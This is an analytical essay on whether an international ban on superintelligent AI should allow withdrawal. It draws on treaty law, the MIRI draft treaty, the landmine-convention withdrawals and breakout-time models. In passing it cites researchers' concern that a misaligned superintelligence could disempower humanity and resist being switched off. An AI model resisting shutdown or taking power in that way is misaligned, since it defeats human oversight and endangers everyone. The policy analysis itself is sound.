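# Treaty withdrawal and the choice between a leaky and a coercive ban on advanced AI

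## The ban, its members and the choice about withdrawal

An international ban on advanced AI is a proposed treaty under which states would promise not to build AI beyond a certain level of ability, and to stop anyone on their territory from building it. The ban would usually target artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would need a rule on withdrawal. If members may withdraw, the states most determined to build the technology can leave, but if they may not, the other members seem to need force to keep in a state that wants to leave.

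In treaty practice, a party is a state that the treaty binds, and a non-party is a state that never joined or has left. Withdrawal is a lawful, announced exit that ends a state's future duties. Breach means breaking the rules while they still apply. A defector is a state that pursues the banned technology, whether it withdraws first, breaks the rules openly or cheats in secret.

### What a ban would prohibit, and why everywhere

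A ban would stop the training of more capable general AI systems but allow most present-day AI. People could still use existing systems, and companies could still build specialised ones, for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Training is the computation that produces an AI model, in which a program adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on a mass of data. The prohibition has to apply well short of ASI, because nobody can predict at what scale of training a dangerous ability will appear. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, therefore presumes that unauthorised development above the treaty's limits is an attempt to build ASI.

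The case for such a drastic rule comes mainly from people who fear losing control of the technology. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, make it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that developers cannot reliably choose a system's goals with current training methods, and that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could disempower or kill everyone. Their case does not depend on that outcome being likely, because even a 10% chance of extinction, they write, is far beyond what governments accept from the nuclear industry. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" result at 10% or more. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still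 Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

A ban in one country would not answer this fear, since a system beyond human control endangers everyone wherever it runs. It would also gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would last until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time to reach the existing frontier, and Scher and colleagues leave open how far beyond it ASI lies. Competition also discourages anyone from pausing first. Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

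### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues released the fullest published text of such a treaty, with fifteen articles, in November 2025. The United States and China lead the coalition because most frontier development happens there and because Scher and colleagues expect the two together to bring in nearly every other state. States that join get access to AI infrastructure, and reluctant ones face sanctions. Both leading countries sit on an Executive Council, which governs by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A technical body under the Council tracks chips, runs inspections and updates the limits. The closely related If Anyone Builds It draft spreads power more widely. Its council has fifteen seats, including five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority.

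The draft's main limits are on the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of a finished model is capped at 10^23. These limits are low by the industry's standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25.

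No government can count another country's computing operations from outside, so the draft controls hardware. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML makes. Parties would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into monitored sites, where inspectors could check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

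Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At half that speed, they would take about two weeks to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations and four years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24. A hidden cluster just under the limit of 16 could therefore easily evade the reporting rule, but would need years to evade the outright prohibition.

Limits on computation alone would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what had taken 10^24 at the start, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The draft therefore also restricts research, especially into more efficient training, better AI chips and anything that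 would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it unavoidable here because they want a halt that could last for decades.

The draft also has an article that attaches conditions to withdrawal. Another article allows parties, as a last resort, to take what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as sabotage or military strikes, against facilities developing ASI, including those of non-parties.

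### Governments and laboratories in December 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. As of December 2026 there is still no such treaty, and Washington and Beijing have agreed on far less. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents, according to official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this agreement and added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Trump has shown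 little interest in going further. He was reluctant to add guardrails at the September meeting with Xi, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the United Nations that month, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the technology.

Other governments are more willing, though what they ask for falls short of a ban. Twenty-two leaders and ministers, from countries including Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Nobody from the American or Chinese government signed it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants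 a G20 deal on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), his proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that it will need the support of the United States and China. So far, only national politicians have proposed a true ban. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports on an American bill that would ban ASI permanently and create a federal department to police the industry.

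The laboratories' proposals concern the pace of AI development. The employees behind Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The last two proposals would allow more capable systems to be built under certain conditions, whereas a ban would forbid building them.

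### Consent, force and inspectors

A ban on advanced AI would have to work without a world legislature or world police. Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state that stayed out of the ban would have no duties under it, even if the parties feared what it was building.

The UN Security Council is the main exception. It can impose sanctions or authorise military force, and its binding decisions apply to every UN member, with or without its consent. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The United States and China, which lead AI development, can therefore each block action against themselves or a friendly state.

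Without authorisation from the UN Security Council, a state's main legal ground for using force on another's territory is self-defence. The UN Charter generally forbids force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", for the victim and for states that come to its aid. Governments and lawyers disagree over how long before an attack the right begins. Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so a state that claimed self-defence for bombing a data centre would have to rely on a broad reading of the article.

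Drafters of AI treaties borrow most from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970 and now with 191 parties. Five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them. The others promised not to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the agency can report a state to the Security Council. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb.

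### The dilemma as an argument

In numbered form, the difficulty about withdrawal runs as follows.

1. If the treaty allows withdrawal, any state that wants to build the banned technology can leave.
2. One builder is enough to defeat the ban.
3. If the treaty forbids withdrawal, keeping an unwilling state in requires force.
4. There is no third arrangement.

Conclusion: a ban that works is coercive.

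The drafters must either allow withdrawal or forbid it (premise 4). If they allow it, the ban fails once a single capable state decides to build (premises 1 and 2). A working ban must therefore forbid withdrawal, which requires force (premise 3).

Premise 1 describes a leaky ban, one that a determined state can escape in time to build what the treaty prohibits. Timing matters because treaties usually impose a notice period before a withdrawal takes effect, and a state also needs time, called breakout time, to produce the technology once it has decided to. Both delays give the other parties a chance to respond.

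Premise 2 separates an AI ban from most arms control. The NPT has survived four more states acquiring nuclear weapons. The If Anyone Builds It draft has no such margin for failure, because its commentary rates a single ASI held by a non-signatory as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

Premise 3 is about a no-exit treaty, which either forbids withdrawal or omits it in a way that lawyers read as forbidding it. A written prohibition does not stop a state that is determined to leave, so the other members must coerce it. They must make it comply through threats or harm, ranging from sanctions through sabotage and air strikes to occupation. The reasoning is that a state that values ASI highly enough will endure sanctions, so its opponents will have to escalate.

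Under premise 4, there is no middle option between a ban that members can leave freely and one that they are forced to stay in. One possible middle option is a self-enforcing agreement, in which every member prefers to stay and no outside enforcer is needed. Another is conditional withdrawal, where a state may leave only after giving up the materials or equipment that make the banned activity possible. Anyone who defends premise 4 must hold that such schemes are still leaky or that they rely indirectly on force.

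People on opposite sides can accept the conclusion. Those who expect ASI to kill everyone may think the threat of air strikes is justified, and MIRI's draft does provide for the use of force. The same reasoning is an argument against having any ban for people who fear a worldwide enforcement regime more than the technology.

The argument is often accompanied by a further claim, (5) that such a ban grows more coercive with time. This does not follow from the four premises, since a treaty could rest on a threat of force that stays the same for fifty years. Under claim 5, enforcement becomes harsher, reaches more people or begins earlier than the members first agreed. Technical progress would create the pressure for these changes. If chips spread and training methods improve despite the restrictions, breakout times shrink and more actors come close to being able to build ASI. The enforcers then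 have to watch smaller clusters and strike on weaker evidence.

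## The legal right to leave a treaty

Premise 1 of the dilemma, that any determined state can leave a treaty that allows withdrawal, is partly a legal claim. The major arms-control treaties allow withdrawal and let each government decide whether to leave. They regulate how a state leaves, especially how much warning it must give the others.

### Withdrawal, breach and termination

Withdrawal, which many treaties call denunciation, normally leaves the treaty in force for everyone else. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, describes it as a unilateral act, meaning that no other party has to approve it. A government usually withdraws by sending a letter of two or three paragraphs to the treaty's depositary, the office that keeps its records.

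A state that breaches a treaty remains a party and is still bound by it. The other parties can apply the treaty's own penalties or, after a serious violation, suspend their obligations toward that state. They can do neither to a state that has properly withdrawn, as Helfer (2005) pointed out in *Exiting Treaties*. They can only deny it the benefits of membership or put pressure on it by means outside the treaty. If the parties to an AI ban bombed a data centre in a state that had lawfully withdrawn, they could not describe the attack as enforcing that state's treaty obligations.

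Suspension pauses a state's duties under a treaty while it stays a member. General treaty law allows suspension where the treaty provides for it, where all the parties agree, and on a few narrow grounds such as another party's serious breach. A state that never joined the treaty has no duties under it to suspend, but one that has signed and not yet ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

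Termination ends a treaty for all its members, and one withdrawal is enough to terminate a treaty between two states. A larger treaty usually survives departures, but it may depend on particular members. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and a legal commentary that Helfer cites assumes that the treaty would terminate if one of those states later withdrew. Similarly, if an AI ban took effect only once the United States and China had both ratified it, either country might be able to end it for all the others by leaving.

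### The general rules in the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, contains the general rules on leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a party may leave as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent after consultation. An exit that ignores the treaty's conditions has no legal effect. If a ban required twelve months' notice and a state began a prohibited training run the day after announcing its departure, it would remain a party until the notice period ended and would be in breach from the start of the run.

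Article 56 presumes that a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that has the right must give twelve months' notice. The vague wording reflects a disagreement in the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the convention. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, one of its rapporteurs, proposed sorting treaties by type. States could leave alliances and most trade agreements, while peace, boundary and disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The Commission split over the list and settled for a test based on the treaty's "nature".

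Under Waldock's scheme, an AI ban with no withdrawal clause would probably have been permanent, because it resembles a disarmament treaty. Under Article 56 as it stands, a government could at least argue that it had a right to leave, so drafters who wanted to prevent withdrawal would be unwise to rely on silence. They would have few models for an express prohibition on withdrawal, though. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knew of no international instrument that contains one.

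A government under pressure might also invoke Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, but its conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use this rule to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on damming the Danube, even though communism had since collapsed in both countries. A state trying to leave an AI ban would find it especially hard to show that a change was unforeseen. The parties would have signed because they expected AI methods to improve and rivals to be tempted, so neither development could easily count as unforeseen.

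Under Article 70, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty once its exit takes effect, but it remains responsible for earlier violations, including any during the notice period. Under Article 43, it also keeps every duty that international law would impose on it without the treaty. Drafters can add to these obligations. Many investment treaties, for example, protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after a state leaves. Without such an addition, a member of an AI ban that had complied until its last day could begin training the next day and owe the other members nothing, because customary law contains no rule against training AI.

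All duties continue during the notice period, so a state that leaves lawfully must keep admitting inspectors and may not start a banned training run until the period ends, though it can prepare in any way the treaty does not forbid. The other parties therefore have the notice period plus most of the breakout time to respond. If a state cheats instead, they have at most the breakout time, and less if they are slow to notice. Article 68 also lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so the parties can use the period to bargain.

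### The supreme-interests clause

Most large arms-control treaties since 1963 share a standard exit clause. The version in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) begins by giving each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", which presents leaving as a power the state already has.

The party may use this right "if it decides" that certain conditions hold. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging. According to Helfer, Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, observed in 1972 that this wording lets the departing state decide every question of fact. That state decides whether the events were extraordinary, whether they were related to the treaty and whether they endangered the state.

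The conditions are strict on paper. "Extraordinary events" must already "have jeopardized" the country's interests, so a government that merely expects to do better outside the treaty does not qualify. The events must also be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". For the NPT, that excludes disputes unrelated to the spread of nuclear weapons. In an AI ban, the same words would probably cover a rival's secret training project, but not a recession that more capable AI might relieve. The interests must also be "supreme", which suggests national survival or something close to it. This requirement would be a weak barrier in an AI ban. A government that feared losing a race to superintelligence could plausibly say that its survival was at stake, since the ban itself rests on the belief that ASI threatens everyone's survival.

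A state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, and must state the events it relies on. Lawyers disagree over whether anyone may reject its reasons. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who negotiated the NPT for the American and Soviet sides, argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that the Council and the other parties may judge those reasons. They point out that Egypt said during the negotiations that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power". However, the United States called withdrawal a sovereign right at the 2005 conference to review the treaty.

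The treaty's text supports the American view to the extent that it gives nobody the power to annul a withdrawal. The Security Council can still act against a threat to peace, whether or not the withdrawal was lawful. The statement of reasons therefore serves to warn the Council, whose members decide how to respond. When North Korea announced its withdrawal, the Council did not order it to stay in the treaty.

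The clause could have been stricter. It dates from the 1963 Moscow negotiations on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Bunn and Timerbaev recount that the American and British delegations brought a draft that listed specific grounds for leaving, including another party's failure to fulfil its obligations and nuclear explosions by a non-party that might endanger the departing state's security. Under the draft, a state that wanted to leave could also have asked for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

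The Americans needed a withdrawal clause to get the treaty through the Senate, where some members might insist on the freedom to resume testing if China tested a bomb (as it did in 1964). The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, resisted the list because he wanted no wording that hinted at China. He also held that any country could already avoid obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests. The negotiators compromised on "extraordinary events" related to the subject matter, and dropped the conference. The wording is vague enough to let each state judge its own case, partly because the Soviets wanted to avoid alluding to China, which was outside the treaty.

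When the American and Soviet delegations adapted the withdrawal clause for the NPT in 1968, they added requirements to notify the Security Council and to state the events that prompted the withdrawal. Brazil wanted more grounds for leaving but found little support. Later treaties vary the terms of withdrawal.

| Treaty | Notice period | Reasons the state must give | Who receives the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
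| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | None, though the state must decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | All other parties |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 1 year | None | The depositary governments |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | The extraordinary events | All other parties and the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | The extraordinary events | All other parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council |
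| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | 6 months | The extraordinary events | All other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council |
| Landmine convention (1997) | 6 months, or longer for a state at war | A full explanation | All other parties, the depositary and the Security Council |

A state can leave any of these treaties without anyone's approval, and a state at peace has to wait no more than a year after giving notice. Premise 1 correctly describes existing arms-control law.

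### Why states write exits into treaties

Governments cannot know how a treaty will turn out when they sign it, and an exit clause lets them leave if it goes badly. Helfer argues in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that exit clauses lead more governments to join and let them accept stricter obligations than they would otherwise risk. The test ban fits this argument, since its American negotiators thought they needed an exit clause to win over the Senate.

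The same clause weakens every member's promise. A state may leave when compliance becomes inconvenient, or threaten to leave to get its way. The United States once gave notice that it would quit the Warsaw Convention, which limits airlines' liability for accidents, then revoked the notice after getting the changes it wanted. Members that expect others to leave also have less reason to invest in complying. A ban as strict as MIRI's draft would require a large investment, and few governments would make it willingly if they expected the United States or China to leave within five years.

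Restricting exit deters hesitant states from joining, and members who cannot leave may cheat if complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Helfer sees an advantage in restricting exit because it weeds out states that are not serious about complying. That would suit a club whose members gain from cooperating among themselves, but it would suit an AI ban poorly because the ban most needs the reluctant states to join.

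Drafters can compromise by allowing exit but slowing it down. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock 2020) describes a theory that withdrawal clauses, especially those with long notice periods, partly offset the temptation to free-ride on other countries' efforts. Consistent with this theory, Helfer reports that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found longer notice periods to be more common in treaties with enforcement problems, where each member is tempted to cheat.

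### How often states leave

Exit clauses are common, though estimates depend on the sample. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found an exit clause in 60% of 142 agreements drawn at random from the UN's published treaty series. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most agreements in the sample have only two parties, so the low figure for security is weak evidence about large disarmament treaties. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) used a larger sample of 234 agreements and found withdrawal provisions in 70%. Escape clauses, which let a state set aside some duties without leaving, appeared in 19%. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal provision, no escape clause and no time limit.

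The main evidence on how often states use these clauses is a database that Helfer compiled from the records of the UN and other treaty offices. It lists 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had ever lost a member this way. Helfer infers that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their members at once.

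The total is hard to interpret. Many departures are formalities, as when a state ratifies a revised labour convention and so automatically leaves the old one. But Helfer left out threats to leave, notices that states revoked in time, and exits from treaties with no exit clause. The larger problem is that governments mostly join treaties that require little of them, so a low rate of departure from those treaties is poor evidence about an AI ban, which would prohibit something that a member may come to want very badly.

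Evidence about the effect of withdrawal on later cooperation is mixed. Helfer expects little damage to a state's reputation if it follows the rules, explains itself and seldom leaves treaties. Some departures have been temporary. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later, and the United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 1984 and returned in 2003. But lawful exits can still cause lasting resentment. When France withdrew from treaty commitments on NATO forces in 1966, its allies were angry enough to seek to punish it, even though they had known of its plans. Across multilateral treaties, prominent withdrawals have affected the other members' behaviour more than obscure ones. Leaving an AI ban would be very prominent, so the departing state should expect consequences in its other dealings. That might deter a government with a modest interest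 in ASI, but would be unlikely to deter one that believed its survival depended on building it.

### The European withdrawals from the landmine convention

The best recent test of a prohibition under strain is the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, also called the Ottawa Treaty. Its members promise never under any circumstances to use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons, and the treaty allows no reservations. Russia, China and the United States never joined. According to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), five of Russia's western neighbours did: Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012 or later. All five began to reconsider their membership after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

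On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Finland later followed. Opponents relied on persuasion, and on 17 June a Cambodian mine survivor handed the treaty's president an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Ten days later Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice of withdrawal.

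The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, at the end of the six-month notice period. Ministers had recommended leaving just over nine months earlier. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, the dates given by MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Lithuania's defence ministry had already said that it would open talks on buying or producing mines once the country had left, according to Ukrinform's *Lithuania officially withdraws from Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines*. Finland stressed that it remained bound by the rest of humanitarian law, as Article 43 of the Vienna Convention also provides.

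*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the five withdrawals as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The convention nevertheless survives with most of its members. It had 166 parties before the five left, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report by the campaign behind the ban. *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (DevelopmentAid, 2026) gives a total of 162 by June 2026, which implies that one state had joined in the meantime. The total was still 162 in early December.

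The five states left as a group because they faced the same danger, and that danger came from a state that had never joined, so the members could not have removed it by complying. Both features of the episode would be worrying in an AI ban. If a non-party seemed close to ASI, its rivals inside the ban might all withdraw at once, and each would have a reasonable case under a supreme-interests clause.

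Ukraine, a party since 2005, had the strongest military reason to leave, but it was the one state that could not, because it was at war. Under the convention, if a departing state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period expires, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The drafters included this rule because they foresaw that members would most want mines during a war. Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, according to The Financial Express' *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025). In July it tried to suspend the convention instead.

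The Ottawa Convention has no suspension clause. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty on the ground of an unforeseen change of circumstances, but that argument would be hard to make here. The Ottawa Convention applies under any circumstances and has a special rule for members at war, so its parties plainly foresaw that a member might be at war. The other parties rejected Ukraine's suspension, and Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* records their position that the convention does not allow it. The dispute was still open in December 2026, when Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reported that Ukraine considered the treaty suspended for the duration of the war, while Canada and the UN held that it could not be.

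Ukraine has meanwhile used anti-personnel mines, and Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) describes this as a grave breach of the convention. The rule that withdrawal cannot take effect during a war kept Ukraine a party and made its conduct unlawful. But nobody was willing to enforce the ban against a country under invasion, so the rule did not stop Ukraine from using mines.

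## How much damage one departure can do to an AI ban

Premise 2 of the dilemma is that an AI ban would fail if even one member left and went on to build ASI. Treaties differ greatly in how much a departure damages them, and the premise holds only for the most fragile kind. The landmine convention, by contrast, lost five members in two months and still binds 162 states.

### Three kinds of ban

Limits on greenhouse gases become a little less effective each time a country leaves. The climate responds to the world's total emissions, so a departure does harm roughly in proportion to the country's share of them. The United States left the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, in 2020 and again in January 2026, but each tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany avoids emitting still reduces warming by as much as before.

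Nuclear non-proliferation can survive a few failures. Each new nuclear power makes nuclear war somewhat likelier, but governments hold these weapons mainly to deter attack, and the weapons do not kill anyone while they sit in storage. The NPT still restrains nearly all its members, although India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan now have nuclear weapons. The treaty would probably collapse if thirty more countries acquired them.

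A third kind of ban fails after one successful violation. An example is a ban on releasing an engineered virus that spreads by itself, because one release anywhere would expose everyone, even if every other state complied.

Suppose ten states are able to build a banned technology, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaving the ban to do so, whatever the others do. Over twenty years, about two of the ten would leave on average. A ban like the NPT could probably withstand that, but a ban that one success can defeat would probably fail, because the chance that all ten stay is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With only two capable states, the chance that both stay rises to 0.99^40, or about 67%.

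### Why one ASI might be enough

Aaron Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft, says in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its opponents, whereas an ASI with the wrong goals would kill its builders along with everyone else. Scher and colleagues also expect that an ASI that obeyed its makers might give them unrivalled economic and military power. Either way, other countries would lose their security, however careful they had been.

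The argument that one departure could defeat an AI ban assumes that ASI would be dangerous globally, that a state could build it before others stopped the project, and that nobody could undo the result. South Africa built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, but people who make this argument doubt that anyone could dismantle a system that planned better than humans and resisted being switched off.

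The assumption about speed rests mostly on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. Anthropic, a leading American developer, warned in June 2026 that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days earlier, so it also had a commercial reason to interest people in what its systems might do.

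A pause could make an eventual intelligence explosion faster. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, imagines a deal in which the US and China hold back AI software but keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works out what would happen if the deal collapsed. Computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and by another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040.

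The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject these assumptions. In their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to stop the technology from spreading. If they are right, a state that left the ban would gain an ordinary technological lead, and its rivals would have years to adjust. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped to write the scenario, acknowledges that the whole argument for the plan is wrong if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s. Forethought also says that a shortage of computing power might prevent a software-driven explosion altogether.

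People who want a ban think ASI could be harmful, but they disagree most about how long it would take to build. If it would take many years, a departure starts a long crisis in which the other members can still act.

### Whether the others can respond in time

A state that leaves the ban still has to build ASI before it has defeated anything. Its departure is containable if

notice period + breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

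The left side is the time available to the other members, and the right side is the time they need. Breakout time means the time needed to finish whatever work remains when the notice period ends, after any preparation the treaty allows. An announced exit reduces the detection time to nearly zero, while secret cheating removes the notice period. "Act" means stopping the project. Even with enough time, the members must also be willing and able to act.

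The following two cases are illustrations, and most of their numbers are invented. The notice period is four months, as Finke (2026) recommends in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The members need six months to agree on a response. After that, air strikes take one month to halt the project, and sanctions take 18. If the state cheats, the members take three months to notice. In the first case, the state keeps its data centres and needs eight months to build ASI. In the second, it has no chips or chip factories and needs ten years to rebuild a supply.

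| Illustrative case | Time available | Time needed with air strikes | Time needed with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its data centres, announces its exit | 4 + 8 = 12 months | 6 + 1 = 7 months | 6 + 18 = 24 months |
| Keeps its data centres, cheats in secret | 8 months | 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 months | 3 + 6 + 18 = 27 months |
| Must rebuild a chip supply, announces its exit | 4 + 120 = 124 months | 7 months | 24 months |
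| Must rebuild a chip supply, cheats in secret | 120 months | 10 months | 27 months |

If the state keeps its data centres, sanctions are too slow against both an announced exit and a secret project. Air strikes are fast enough against an announced exit, but they succeed against a secret project only if the members decide in less than four months. If the state has to rebuild a chip supply, sanctions have years to work, and there would still be time if the members took five years to notice the project. The choice about hardware therefore affects both whether a ban can work and how much force it needs.

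The ten-year figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who acknowledge that allowing AI chips to exist might make breakout too quick for anyone to prevent. If the world scrapped its existing chips and the industry that makes them, they estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They would still allow monitored chips so that people could keep using present-day AI. They hope that strong verification and a firm will to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter warning.

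Removing a state's data centres but leaving it able to buy chips would gain much less time. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre allows twelve. Dismantling the chip industry, however, could make hidden chips more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 would matter little while rivals had many millions, but it could give its owner a large advantage if nobody else had any.

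The eight-month breakout time in the first case is the least certain number in the table, because nobody knows how far today's systems are from ASI. If stored computing power cut it to two weeks, as in Forethought's calculation for 2033, a secret project would finish before the members noticed it. An announced exit would leave them four and a half months, which is too little for a government that needed six to decide, so they would have to decide on their response in advance.

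Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how this margin shrinks during a pause. Two countries stop advancing, with one of them six months behind, and the follower then secretly resumes. Part of its progress comes from its own research and part from copying the leader. In a simplified version with constant research speed, it catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, where G is the initial gap in capability, a is the follower's own progress per month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying. Copying slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If it contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research at the start, closing a six-month lag takes about twelve months.

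In the full model, computing capacity doubles every six months even while both countries comply. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, one that waits a year needs 8.6, and one that waits two years needs 5.7, although its visible lag is the same each time. A response that takes ten months would be in time against cheating at the start but too late a year afterwards. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months if it cheated at the start. Gan chose these inputs to describe a scenario, so the results are a better guide to the direction of change than to how long any treaty would last.

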